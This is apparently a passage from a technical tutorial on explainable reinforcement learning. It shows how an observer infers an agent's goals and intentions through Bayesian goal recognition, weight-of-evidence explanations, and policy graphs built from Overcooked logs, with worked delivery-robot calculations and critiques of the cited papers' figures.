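Suppose the delivery robot takes one step towards the door. The observer considers two goals, gives them equal priors and sets β to 1.

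| Goal | Cheapest plan with the step | Cheapest plan without it | Δ | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 8 | 10 | +2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Recharge | 9 | 7 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The step lowers the plan cost of delivery by 2 units and raises that of recharging by 2 units, so delivery gets a probability of 0.88. The likelihoods and posteriors match only because the two likelihoods happen to add up to 1.

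The figure of 0.88 depends heavily on the observer's priors and choice of β. If the robot recharges four times as often as it delivers, the priors are 0.2 for delivery and 0.8 for recharging, and the same step gives delivery a probability of only 0.65. With equal priors, delivery gets 0.73 when β is 0.5 and 0.98 when β is 2. An observer who has watched the robot on many trips with known goals can estimate both the priors and β. Otherwise they are guesses, and the result should not be read as accurate to two decimal places.

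Comparing with a plan that avoids the observed moves helps keep the observer from concluding too much from them. If the only way out of the storeroom is a narrow corridor, no plan can avoid it, so the likelihood of entering the corridor is 1 for both goals and the observer learns nothing about which one the agent has. In an open hall with many equally short routes to the door, avoiding a particular step may not make the route any longer, and the likelihood of that step given the delivery goal is then one half.

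### Explaining the inference to a person

An answer like "Probably delivering, 0.88" doesn't let the asker judge whether the inference was reasonable. In *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025), Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues first studied how people justify such guesses. They collected 864 explanations from 36 people who watched partial games of Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes to marked places. They also studied expert commentary on the strategy game StarCraft. In both games, people often pointed to a single telling move, such as the Sokoban player stepping round to the far side of a box.

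Their method selects such a move by its weight of evidence. With equal priors, this is the logarithm of the ratio of one goal's probability to another's. The robot's step towards the door has a weight of log(0.88/0.12), or about 2. To answer "why this goal?", the system cites the move with the highest weight. To answer "why not that other goal?", it cites the move with the lowest weight and adds what the agent would have done instead.

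In the paper's example, an agent crosses a grid with three possible destinations. Its first moves fit all three equally well. It then turns right, although reaching the first destination would have required going up. Later it goes up, although the shortest path to the third destination was to the right. The second destination is therefore the best guess. To explain this guess, the system cites the final upward move. When asked why the goal isn't the first destination, it cites the right turn and adds that the agent would otherwise have gone up.

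The probabilities at each step take in all the moves so far, so the weights accumulate. For the second destination against the first, the weights are 0.28, 0.51, 0.69 and 0.85. The system therefore cites the last move, although the largest single increase came with the right turn. The last move is a reasonable choice in this grid because it also rules out the third destination. On a long trip, however, the rule could cite a routine step near the end instead of the turn that revealed the goal.

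Alshehri and colleagues ran three studies with people. In the first, three annotators chose the most important moves in 15 Sokoban scenarios. The system's choices fully matched theirs for "why" questions in 11 scenarios and for "why not" questions in 14. In the mismatches the researchers examined, the annotators had tended to choose the same move for both questions, and when they later saw their choices alongside the system's, they preferred the system's.

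In the second study, 65 participants watched short Sokoban clips, saw the recogniser's output and predicted the player's goal. Those who also got explanations predicted significantly better (p = 0.03) and rated the system as more reliable and safer. The researchers count their hypothesis about trust as confirmed, but the differences in confidence and predictability were not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.10 and 0.18). The comparison group got no explanation, so the study can't show that weight of evidence works better than another kind of explanation.

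The third study used a more realistic task, in which 280 people judged from a tracking map where a vessel was heading and whether it was doing something illegal. Some had no help, some saw only the recogniser's output, and others also saw explanations. Alshehri and colleagues report that their explanations improved on the baselines.

An explanation that only supports the system's top guess can make a wrong guess more convincing. Two later projects try to counter this. *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition* (Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence for and against the possible goals and leaves the judgement to the user. In another maritime study, this improved accuracy, speed and reliance on the system in complex scenarios compared with two baselines. *Generating Impact and Critique Explanations of Predictions made by a Goal Recognizer* (da Silva Ferreira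 Junior, Zukerman and colleagues) keeps the top guess but adds any evidence against it.

### Where goal recognition breaks down

The method assumes that the agent prefers routes to its goal that take little effort. A trained agent may wander, repeat itself or get stuck. Suppose the robot circles because of a broken sensor, and circling adds 4 units of effort to delivery and 6 to recharging. The likelihoods are 0.018 and 0.0025, so the robot's behaviour fits neither goal. But Bayes' rule compares only the goals on the list, so it gives delivery a probability of 0.88, the same as after a purposeful step towards the door.

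A goal missing from the list causes the same problem. If the robot is heading to a repair bench that nobody listed, the probabilities of delivering and recharging still add up to 1. Checking the likelihoods before Bayes' rule rescales them can warn the observer. Another option is to add "none of these" as a third candidate with a fixed likelihood of one half, which is what the formula gives when cost makes no difference. With equal priors for all three, delivery has a probability of 0.59 after the step towards the door and 0.03 after the circle. The third candidate stops the system from confidently naming a wrong goal, though it doesn't identify the missing one.

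Two goals can also share a route. If the door and the charger are both at the far end of the corridor, the robot's early moves favour neither goal, so the posterior equals the prior. An observer who knows that nine in ten trips are deliveries will answer "deliver" with a probability of 0.9, having learned nothing from the robot's movements. That may be a reasonable guess, but the asker should know that it is based only on past trips.

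A designer can make shared routes less of a problem by changing the agent or its surroundings. Persiani and Hellström trained an agent to cross tunnels that contained patches of different colours, with one colour as its target. They then penalised actions that an observer would associate with another target. With the strongest penalty, their score for how clearly the agent's movements revealed its target rose from 0.30 to 0.51, but the share of tunnels it crossed without hitting an obstacle fell from 0.99 to 0.87. Changing the surroundings could mean moving the charger so that the routes separate earlier. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2025) automates this kind of redesign, including for agents that don't take the best route. In its experiments with people, the altered environments made the participants' goals easier to recognise.

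Goals can also change during a trip. Ten steps towards the door are good evidence that the robot intends to deliver, but if someone then cancels the order, those steps still count in favour of delivery after the robot has turned round. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum included a version of their model in which the goal can change along the way. A simpler fix is to give recent moves more weight, which makes the answer change sooner but also makes it more sensitive to a single odd step.

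Finally, the observer's model of the world has to be right. Ramírez and Geffner assume that each action has one predictable effect and that the agent and the observer both know the full starting situation. If the robot knows about a locked door and the observer doesn't, a sensible detour looks like a trip to somewhere else. The planner also has to be fast, because the answer can be out of date if the robot finishes its errand first. Alshehri and colleagues timed a related recogniser, including its explanations, on eight standard sets of problems. The average time ranged from 0.14 seconds for a simple kitchen problem to 222 seconds for a complicated travel problem.

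Several of these assumptions are doubtful in Overcooked. The partner moves unpredictably, a step that is easy now may be blocked a moment later, and a trained network may not follow anything close to the most efficient plan. An observer can also infer the goal from logs of what the agent has done, by counting how often it went on to deliver soup from similar situations. This doesn't require assuming that the agent plans well.

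## Building a model of an opaque agent from its logs

An asker who can't see an agent's code, reward or internal state may still have recordings of what it did. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues turn such recordings into a *policy graph*, a statistical model of the agent's behaviour. Building one takes four steps:

1. Record many episodes, each of them one run of the task from start to finish. At every time step, log the state and the action the agent took.
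2. Choose a *state description*, which reduces each full state to a short list of facts. For the delivery robot, the facts might be whether it holds a parcel, whether it is at the door and whether it is charging.
3. Count how often the agent was in each described state, what it did there and which described state came next.
4. List the desires to test, written in terms of the same facts.

For each Overcooked agent, the researchers recorded 1,500 episodes of up to 400 time steps, for a total of at most 600,000 steps. They recommend storing the full states as well as the descriptions, so that an asker who later wants a different description can count again without new recordings.

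### Where policy graphs came from

*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) describes a way for robots to summarise their own controllers and answer questions from the people working with them. One explanation from the paper is that a robot moved north because it was south of the delivery area. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) presents an algorithm that builds graphs by grouping states from which the agent goes on to behave alike. The algorithm needs the agent's value function, an estimate of the future reward from each state, and an outsider rarely has this.

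Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment*, applied policy graphs to Overcooked, where an agent's actions can depend on its partner. At that stage, people could use the graphs to find out when an agent takes an action, but not for what purpose. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues added desires and a way to compute how likely the agent is to fulfil each one from its current state.

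### Counting what the robot does

The counts give three kinds of probability. P(s) is the share of time steps that the agent spends in described state s. P(a|s), the agent's policy, is the share of its time steps in s at which it takes action a. P(s'|s,a) is the share of the time steps with action a in s that are followed by described state s'. If the robot was empty-handed at 1,000 time steps and picked up a parcel at 600 of them, its probability of picking one up when empty-handed is 0.6.

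Suppose the robot's logs give these figures:

| Described state | Action | Probability | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-handed (E) | Picks up a parcel | 0.6 | P |
| | Waits | 0.3 | E |
| | Leaves to charge | 0.1 | L |
| Parcel in corridor (P) | Goes to the door | 0.9 | Q |
| | Leaves to charge | 0.1 | L |
| Parcel at door (Q) | Drops it | 0.95 | E |
| | Steps back | 0.05 | P |
| Charging (L) | Finishes charging | 1 | E |

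The robot puts down any parcel before it charges, so it always leaves the charger empty-handed. In the graph, each described state is a node and each row of the table is a link. The probabilities on the links leaving a node add up to 1. P(s) is the share of time steps that a robot behaving this way spends in each state over a long log: about 42% empty-handed, 27% in the corridor with a parcel, 24% at the door with a parcel and 7% charging.

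Every action in the table has a single outcome, so P(s'|s,a) is always 1. In Overcooked, an action can have several outcomes. When both agents step towards the same tile, chance decides which of them gets it, and the partner's moves also change the state. The graph treats the partner as part of the world, so the old P(s'|s,a) can be wrong with a new partner even though the agent is the same.

The counts can also reveal behaviour with no obvious purpose. In one state that Domènech i Vila and colleagues describe, an agent holds a dish and faces the onion supply. It steps right 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time it tries to take an onion, which has no effect because its hands are full.

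### What the description leaves out

To find the probability of a sequence, the asker multiplies the probabilities of its steps. An empty-handed robot has a 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.51 chance of picking up a parcel, going straight to the door and dropping it. Multiplying this way is valid only if, given the described state, knowing how the agent got there would not improve the prediction, a condition called the Markov property.

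The robot's table almost certainly violates it, because the description omits the battery level. A robot that has just left the charger will hardly ever turn back, while one with a nearly flat battery almost always will. The table gives both a probability of 0.1, which is correct as an average over the log but wrong for nearly every individual visit.

Adding "battery low" to the description fixes this, but it doubles the number of possible states and leaves fewer visits for each. The standard error of a counted probability p after n visits, which is the typical size of its sampling error, is

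√(p(1 − p)/n).

For p = 0.6, the standard error is about 0.015 after 1,000 visits and 0.15 after 10. With 1,000 visits, the true value is probably between 0.57 and 0.63, but with 10 it could easily be between 0.3 and 0.9. If only one in a hundred of the robot's empty-handed visits happens with a low battery, splitting state E by battery level turns 1,000 visits into 990 and 10, with only 10 for the low-battery state the asker wanted to learn about. The formula assumes that visits are independent, but visits within an episode tend to resemble each other, so the real error is usually larger.

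Small samples can also miss rare actions. The robot steps back from the door 5% of the time, so there is a 60% chance that ten visits to the door include no such step. The graph would then show the robot dropping its parcel every time. The asker also can't use the graph to work out what would have happened if the agent had taken an action that never occurs in the logs, because no outcome was recorded for it.

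The number of possible states grows quickly with the number of variables. Domènech i Vila and colleagues described Overcooked with ten variables, each with four to eight possible values, giving 37,324,800 combinations. Even if 600,000 recorded steps were all in different states, they would cover only 1.6% of these combinations. Most combinations never come up in play, but some unrecorded ones do. For an unrecorded state, the researchers used the counts from a recorded state that differed in one variable. If there wasn't one, they treated all actions as equally likely.

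### Four descriptions of the same kitchen

In their preprint, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues compare four descriptions of Overcooked, D1 to D4. D1 records what the agent is holding, each pot's stage, and the agent's best next move towards each kind of item. For example, the onion variable is "left" if the quickest way to an onion starts with a step left, and "interact" if the agent is already facing one. Recording a direction instead of coordinates reduces the number of states. D2 adds what the partner is holding, D3 adds the partner's compass direction from the agent, and D4 adds both.

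The researchers judged the descriptions by three measures. *Action entropy* is the uncertainty about what the agent will do next, given its described state:

H_a(s) = −Σ_a P(a|s) log₂ P(a|s).

Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when the agent always takes the same action, 1 when it is equally likely to take either of two, and 2.58 when all six Overcooked actions are equally likely. The delivery robot has an action entropy of 1.30 bits when empty-handed and 0.29 bits at the door with a parcel. To score a whole graph, the researchers average the entropy over states, weighting each by P(s). For the robot, this gives 0.74 bits.

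*World entropy* is the remaining uncertainty about the next described state once the action is known:

H_w(s) = −Σ_a P(a|s) Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) log₂ P(s'|s,a).

It is zero for the robot, because every action in its table has one outcome. The two entropies add up to the total uncertainty about what happens next.

The third measure is the reward lost by a *surrogate agent*, a program that plays the game using only the policy graph. At each step, it reduces the current state to its description, looks up P(a|s) and picks an action at random with those probabilities. The loss is the original agent's average reward minus the surrogate's. If the surrogate does much worse, the description probably omits something the original agent relies on.

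The figures below are for an agent trained to play with an imitation of a human partner, and for an agent that acts at random.

| Kitchen and agent | Description | Action entropy | World entropy | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, human-collaborating | D1 | 1.46 | 0.52 | 60.96 |
| | D2 | 1.41 | 0.74 | 34.66 |
| | D3 | 1.38 | 0.72 | 25.26 |
| | D4 | 1.31 | 0.90 | 7.36 |
| Random 0, human-collaborating | D1 | 1.70 | 0.48 | 107.99 |
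| | D2 | 1.57 | 0.68 | 107.99 |
| | D3 | 1.65 | 0.79 | −0.61 |
| | D4 | 1.49 | 0.91 | −8.61 |
| Simple, random | D1 | 2.57 | 0.80 | −0.69 |
| | D4 | 2.54 | 1.02 | −0.98 |

The preprint gives the last column with the opposite signs, although its formula subtracts the surrogate's reward from the original's. The −107.99 printed for Random 0 must be a loss, since the original pair's entire average reward was 107.99.

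In Simple, the original pair earned 251 points on average. A surrogate using D1 earned about 24% less, and one using D4 earned 3% less. In Random 0, where the agents have to pass items across a counter, surrogates using D1 and D2 scored nothing. Adding the partner's direction restored the whole reward. World entropy rose between D1 and D4 in both kitchens, which is unsurprising because when the description includes the partner, the graph also has to predict the partner's next move.

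More detail doesn't always help. An agent trained from scratch with another learner, in a kitchen called Unident_s, earned about 758 points with its partner. Its surrogates lost 7.58 points under all four descriptions, while world entropy more than doubled between D1 and D4. In that case, D1 is the better choice because it is easier to read and needs less data. (This agent's printed losses in all three kitchens are whole percentages of its pair's reward, so they are probably rounded, and small differences between them mean little.)

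Action entropy is a poor guide on its own. In Random 0, it is lower for D2 than for D3, yet the D2 surrogate scored zero and the D3 surrogate matched the original. Adding facts to a description never raises action entropy measured on the same logs, and can lower it by chance. At the extreme, a state that appears only once in the logs has an action entropy of zero, because the agent took only one action there. The random agent's entropy falls from 2.57 to 2.54 between D1 and D4 even though no description can help predict its actions, which gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. The human-collaborating agent's entropy drops further in the same kitchen, from 1.46 to 1.31, so most of that drop is probably real.

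### What a good surrogate proves

A surrogate can match the original agent's score and still behave differently. Domènech i Vila and colleagues report an earlier test on Cartpole, a task in which an agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. The original agent kept the pole up for the full 200 steps in 78.65% of episodes, and its surrogate did so in 78.16%. But the correlation between the two agents was only 0.26 for the motion of the cart and 0.55 for the motion of the pole.

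A surrogate that outscores the original agent is also a warning sign, because a model that leaves out the agent's mistakes is a less accurate guide to what the agent is doing. In Overcooked, Domènech i Vila and colleagues tried "greedy" surrogates, which always take the most frequent action in each described state. These beat the original agents in the Simple and Unident_s kitchens but failed in Random 1. Surrogates that sampled from all the recorded actions followed the originals more consistently, so the researchers recommend that version for explanations.

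Even a close match is evidence only about behaviour. *CausalXRL* (2026) builds a different kind of surrogate, but its models are also meant to be faithful to the agent's recorded behaviour, not to its internal reasoning. Matching the behaviour is enough for the weak sense of intention but not for the strong one, in which the agent holds the goal.

Measuring lost reward also requires access to the environment and its scoring rule, which an outsider may not have. With only the logs, the asker can build the graph from some of the episodes and check how much probability it gives to the agent's actions in the rest. This test also shows when a description is too detailed for the data, since counts based on one or two visits will predict new episodes badly.

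Someone who can run the agent on states they choose may not need a surrogate for every question. In *STACHE*, Elashkin and Grumberg (2025) search outwards from a given state for the smallest changes that would make the agent act differently. Their search is exact, so it avoids the errors a surrogate introduces, but it explains only a single action and doesn't identify the agent's goal.

### The traffic light

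Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use a toy example to show why low entropy can favour the wrong description. An agent faces a traffic light and can go up, left, down or right. It gains a reward for going up on green and a penalty for going up on red. No other action brings a reward or penalty, and the agent's actions don't affect the next colour. The agent always goes up on green and left on yellow. On red, it picks left, down or right with equal probability. This policy earns the highest possible reward.

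Suppose the light is red 50% of the time, yellow 45% and green 5%, and the description can distinguish only two states. The "green-apart" description merges red with yellow, and the "red-apart" description merges yellow with green.

With Green-apart, the agent's action on green is certain. In the merged state, it goes left 65% of the time and down or right 17.5% each, for an entropy of 1.29 bits. The weighted average is

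0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 1.29 = 1.22 bits.

With Red-apart, there are three equally likely actions on red, for an entropy of 1.58 bits. In the merged state, the agent goes left 90% of the time and up 10%, for an entropy of 0.47 bits. The weighted average is

0.5 × 1.58 + 0.5 × 0.47 = 1.03 bits.

The preprint gives 0.89 for Green-apart and 0.71 for Red-apart. The calculation produces these figures if it uses natural logarithms instead of base 2 and omits the 0.95 weight for Green-apart. Red-apart has the lower entropy either way, so it looks like the better description.

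Red-apart is the worse one. A surrogate using it can't tell green from yellow, so it goes up on only 10% of greens and earns a tenth of the reward. A surrogate using Green-apart always goes up on green and never on red, so it earns the full reward. Entropy doesn't reflect this difference because green is rare, while red comes up half the time and dominates the average, even though the random choice on red doesn't affect the reward.

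Giving every described state the same weight reverses the ranking, with 0.64 bits for Green-apart and 1.03 for Red-apart. But a state with three recorded visits would then count as much as one with thousands. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues propose judging a description by the goals the asker cares about. The goal "go up on green" can be written exactly with Green-apart but not with Red-apart, which has no state that means "the light is green".

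The example also shows the risk of letting software choose the description. Some methods use a decision tree, which repeatedly splits states into groups according to how the agent acts. A tree limited to one split, selected by weighted entropy, would choose Red-apart. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues add that automatic splits can be hard to interpret, such as a "high sugar" state whose threshold is a number the tree selected. *From Actions to Words* (2025) instead turns each logged state and action into a sentence and uses a language model to summarise the agent's policy. The summary is easy to read, but it doesn't supply the counts that a policy graph needs. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues leave the choice of description as an open problem for environments such as chess, or where the agent sees only images.

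### Writing the desires down

Once the description is fixed, the asker can write each desire as a pair ⟨S_d, a_d⟩, where S_d is now a set of described states. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested three desires in Overcooked, all with "interact" as the action a_d.

| Desire | Described states in S_d |
|---|---|
| Serve soup | Holding soup, facing the serving tile |
| Start cooking | Holding an onion, facing an empty pot |
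| Cook | Holding an onion, facing a pot that already has one or two onions |

The two cooking desires are separate because topping up a pot is usually better than starting another. The first pot can then cook while the agent fills the second. In kitchens with two pots, each pot has its own pair of cooking desires. The published descriptions define "cooking" differently, which matters to anyone reusing them. A "cooking" pot holds one or two onions in the 2025 paper by Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, but three onions and a running timer in the work of Domènech i Vila and colleagues.

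The robot's delivery desire is ⟨{Q}, drop⟩. Two sums over the graph provide a first test of any desire:

P(s ∈ S_d) = Σ P(s), and P(a_d | s ∈ S_d) = Σ P(a_d|s) P(s) / P(s ∈ S_d),

where both sums run over the states in S_d. The first is how often the agent has the chance to fulfil the desire, and the second is how often it takes that chance. For the robot's deliveries, they are 0.24 and 0.95. A desire can fail on either one. In Unident_s, the human-collaborating agent never reached a state in which it could fulfil any of the listed desires. Its pair still averaged 102 points, but the partner did all the work.

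Some goals don't fit this form, such as keeping a pole upright, which means staying in a set of states, or winning a race, which means passing from one state to another. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues expect the method to extend to both kinds of goal but haven't tested it on goals that involve staying in a set of states. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) extends the form slightly by allowing any of several actions to fulfil a desire. For example, a car can fulfil "lane keeping" by braking, accelerating or going straight. A goal that broad applies to a car most of the time, so the asker learns little from hearing it.

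### Why the asker has to supply them

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that software searching the logs for desires by statistics alone can turn up meaningless patterns, and that the asker would then have to work out why the agent should want any of them. At the traffic light, for instance, a search for states in which the agent always does the same thing would find "go left on yellow", which achieves nothing. It would miss "don't go up on red", because the agent's actions on red look random. When the asker proposes a desire, they already know why it might be worth pursuing and only have to check whether the agent has it.

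*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in a similar way. The user defines a pattern of behaviour as a function that takes a policy and returns a number for how strongly the policy shows that pattern. This is more flexible than a set of states and an action, but the user has to write the function, and the researchers haven't yet implemented a method that explains the result.

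If the agent's true goal isn't on the list, the answer depends on what the agent does while pursuing it. In Random 0, one agent in each pair can't reach the pots or the serving tile, and its useful work is passing onions and dishes across the counter. None of the listed desires covers this, so the graph yields no intention for that agent. The asker computes the chance of fulfilling each desire separately, so the chances can all be close to zero. Goal recognition with a planner doesn't allow this.

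An unlisted goal is harder to notice when it leads the agent to perform a listed action. Suppose an agent has learned only to empty its hands, and the nearest place to put an onion is usually a pot. The logs would show it reliably putting onions into pots, and the asker would get the answer "cook". That answer would predict the agent's next move well until someone cleared a space on the counter beside it, and the agent put the onion there instead.

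## Computing the present intention and giving the answer

The first test of a desire covers only the moments when the agent could fulfil it with its next action. The delivery robot is at the door with a parcel in about 24% of its time steps, so for the other 76% the asker has to look further ahead. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues do this using an *intention value*, I_d(s), the probability that the agent fulfils desire d starting from described state s. They argue that it captures both parts of having an intention, because the recorded outcomes show that the agent can fulfil the desire from s and the recorded actions show how committed it is to doing so.

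### Adding up the paths

The agent can usually fulfil a desire in many ways. Each way is a sequence of states and actions that leads from s to a state in S_d, where the agent then takes the action a_d. The intention value adds up their probabilities:

I_d(s) = Σ_seq P(seq) × P(a_d | last state of seq).

The sum runs over every sequence that reaches S_d without fulfilling the desire on the way. P(seq) is the product of P(a|s) × P(s'|s,a) over the steps of the sequence.

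Assume for now that charging ends the robot's shift, so a robot that leaves to charge makes no more deliveries. From the corridor with a parcel, the simplest sequence is to go to the door and drop the parcel, with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The robot might also reach the door, step back into the corridor, and return before dropping the parcel. Each such detour multiplies the probability by 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. The robot could make any number of detours, but the total is finite:

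0.855 × (1 + 0.045 + 0.045² + …) = 0.855 / (1 − 0.045) = 0.895.

### Solving equations instead

Listing sequences becomes unmanageable in a graph with many loops. The asker can get the same values from a set of linear equations, because a state's value is the average of the values of the states that may follow it, with fulfilment counting as 1. For a state outside S_d,

I_d(s) = Σ_a Σ_s' P(a|s) P(s'|s,a) I_d(s').

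For a state in S_d, the fulfilling action contributes its own probability and the other actions contribute as before:

I_d(s) = P(a_d|s) + Σ_{a ≠ a_d} Σ_s' P(a|s) P(s'|s,a) I_d(s').

Any state from which the agent can't fulfil the desire gets 0. With E for empty-handed, P for in the corridor with a parcel, Q for at the door with a parcel and L for charging, the robot's equations are:

- I(Q) = 0.95 + 0.05 I(P)
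- I(P) = 0.9 I(Q) + 0.1 I(L)
- I(E) = 0.6 I(P) + 0.3 I(E) + 0.1 I(L)
- I(L) = 0

The solution is 0.995 for Q, 0.895 for P and 0.767 for E. The value for P matches the sum over paths.

In *Model Checking Meets Probability*, Katoen demonstrates the equivalence with a procedure that simulates a six-sided die by tossing a coin. The procedure can loop, so infinitely many sequences of tosses end in a four. Adding up their probabilities and solving the equations both give 1/6. Katoen also notes that the equations have exactly one solution once the hopeless states are set to 0. Without that rule, the equation for a charger that the robot never leaves would be I(L) = I(L), which any number satisfies.

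### The published algorithm

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues work backwards from the states where the agent can fulfil the desire. Their algorithm goes as follows:

1. Set I_d(s) to 0 for every state.
2. For each state in S_d, take P(a_d|s), the probability of the fulfilling action there, as the first increment.
3. Add the increment to that state's value.
4. Find the state's parents, which are the states that lead directly to it in the logs.
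5. For a parent outside S_d, multiply the increment by the probability of moving from the parent to this state. For a parent in S_d, do the same but count only moves made by actions other than a_d.
6. If the product is at least ε, a small cut-off, make it the parent's increment and repeat from step 3 for the parent. Otherwise, discard it.

For the robot, the algorithm starts by adding 0.95 to Q. The only parent of Q is P, which gets 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The parents of P are E, which gets 0.6 × 0.855 = 0.513, and Q, which gets another 0.05 × 0.855 = 0.043 because the robot sometimes steps back from the door. The robot also sometimes waits, so E is its own parent and gets a further 0.3 × 0.513 = 0.154. The increments keep shrinking until they fall below the cut-off.

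Q is also a parent of E, because a robot that drops its parcel is then empty-handed. Step 5 stops the algorithm from using that link. Otherwise, the value of Q would include later deliveries too, and the result would be the expected number of deliveries before the end of the shift, which is 4.3 from the door and 3.3 from the empty-handed state. Either number would confuse an asker who expected a probability.

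### What the cut-off does

Without the cut-off ε, the algorithm would follow the robot's loops forever. The preprint by Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues gives 0.0001 as the usual value of ε. The surviving paths from a state are mutually exclusive and each has a probability of at least 0.0001, so no state can receive more than about 10,000 increments. When charging ends the shift, the cut-off lowers each of the robot's values by less than 0.0004.

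The cut-off removes paths because they are improbable, whatever their length. For example, if a robot waits at the door in 99% of time steps and drops its parcel in the other 1%, the algorithm keeps paths of up to 459 steps. So ε doesn't limit how far ahead the algorithm looks.

Many improbable paths can also add up to a near certainty. Suppose a robot crosses a hall with 14 pillars, passing each on the left or right with equal probability, and always delivers its parcel at the far end. If the state description records which side it takes at each pillar, there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 routes, each with a probability of about 0.00006. The algorithm discards all of them and gives delivery a value of 0 at the start of the hall, although the correct value is 1. With 13 pillars, the algorithm keeps every route and gives the correct value.

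Programs that check probabilistic systems have a well-known related problem. They often compute such probabilities by repeatedly improving an estimate, and traditionally stop when two successive estimates differ by less than some ε. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger, 2025) points out that this rule doesn't guarantee precision. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) makes the same point for decision problems with a single agent, and describes a remedy that computes both a lower and an upper bound, so that the gap between them limits the error. The backward algorithm uses a different stopping rule, but its result is also only a lower bound, since it leaves paths out. For a graph of a few thousand states, solving the equations directly is a simpler fix.

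### Why "eventually" is not "now"

In the table built from its logs, the robot returns to work empty-handed after charging, so the last equation becomes I(L) = I(E). The solution is then exactly 1 in all four states. The robot keeps coming back to the door, where it has a 95% chance of dropping its parcel each time, so it is certain to deliver one eventually.

This happens with any agent that keeps repeating its work. As Katoen explains, a process on a finite graph always ends up in a group of states that it never leaves, and it visits each of them again and again. Any desire the agent has some chance of fulfilling within the group therefore has a value of 1 throughout the group. If the asker adds a desire to recharge, written ⟨{L}, finish charging⟩, it also gets 1 everywhere. The answer to "what do you want to do now?" is then "deliver and recharge" at every moment, which doesn't help someone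 standing in the robot's way.

The cut-off doesn't solve this. With ε set to 0.0001, the algorithm gives delivery 0.999 at the door, 0.994 in the corridor, and 0.980 both when the robot is empty-handed and when it is charging.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe intentions as desires that the agent should accomplish "soon", but their formula has no time limit. The two remedies below and their figures are additions to their published work.

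The first is to count only fulfilments within k steps. The asker sets every value to 0 for k = 0, then applies the same equations k times, each time using the previous round's values on the right-hand side. With a limit of three steps, the robot's values separate clearly:

| Described state | Deliver, no limit | Recharge, no limit | Deliver within 3 steps | Recharge within 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
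| Empty-handed (E) | 1 | 1 | 0.513 | 0.190 |
| Parcel in corridor (P) | 1 | 1 | 0.855 | 0.100 |
| Parcel at door (Q) | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.100 |
| Charging (L) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The limit has to suit the task. With a limit of ten steps, delivery still gets 0.967 while the robot is charging, so the old problem returns. But three steps would be far too few in Overcooked, where a full pot takes 20 steps to cook. An agent standing next to the pot with a dish would get a value of 0 for serving soup.

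The second remedy is to ask which listed desire the agent will fulfil first. The values from the version in which charging ends the shift can be reused here, since they are the robot's chances of delivering before it next charges. In the corridor with a parcel, it delivers first with probability 0.895 and charges first with probability 0.105. This remedy doesn't require choosing a number of steps, but it makes each value depend on what else is on the list. If the asker added "pick up a parcel", an empty-handed robot's value for delivery would fall to 0, because it always picks up a parcel before delivering one.

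### High values without trying

An intention value predicts what the agent will bring about, which can include outcomes the agent isn't aiming at. For example, if a robot has no charger and the asker lists "shut down with an empty battery" as a desire, that desire has an intention value of 1 whatever the robot does.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a stricter definition, under which an agent with perfect knowledge of its environment intends to reach a goal only if no other policy would make it more likely to succeed. By this standard, the delivery robot doesn't intend to deliver before its next charge, because it has a 0.895 chance from the corridor, while a robot that never turned back would be certain to succeed. That seems too strict for trained agents, which often behave a little erratically. The definition also requires knowing what the best policy could achieve, and logs of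 one agent don't contain this.

The stricter test still doesn't exclude the empty battery, since every policy leads to it. To exclude it, the asker would need to know how likely an empty battery is for an agent that isn't pursuing one. If the asker can't find this out, they can at least leave inevitable outcomes off the list.

### The commitment threshold

Almost every desire has some chance of coming true, so an answer that listed every value above 0 would be long and misleading. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues worry that people would read too much into small probabilities. They therefore let the asker set a *commitment threshold*, C, which is the lowest value at which the asker is willing to believe that the agent is pursuing a desire. The rule for answering is:

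- Report every desire d with I_d(s) ≥ C.
- If there is none, say that no intention can be named.

The robot's answers at two thresholds, with the three-step values, are:

| Described state | Answer at C = 0.8 | Answer at C = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty-handed (E) | No intention can be named | Deliver (0.513) |
| Parcel in corridor (P) | Deliver (0.855) | Deliver (0.855) |
| Parcel at door (Q) | Deliver (0.993) | Deliver (0.993) |
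| Charging (L) | Recharge (1) | Recharge (1) |

Lowering the threshold to 0.5 adds an answer for the empty-handed robot, but that answer will be wrong about half the time over the next three steps. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Someone deciding whether to hold a door open can accept 0.5, while someone about to step in front of the robot should want more than 0.8. Coverage and expected fulfilment measure how well a choice of C works over the whole log.

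The program can compute all the values in advance, so to answer, it only has to reduce the current state to its description and look up the values for that description. This is fast enough to plot an agent's intention values while it acts. In one such plot from Random 0, the agent has no intention for stretches, and then the values rise suddenly when its partner passes items over the counter.

### Putting the answer into words

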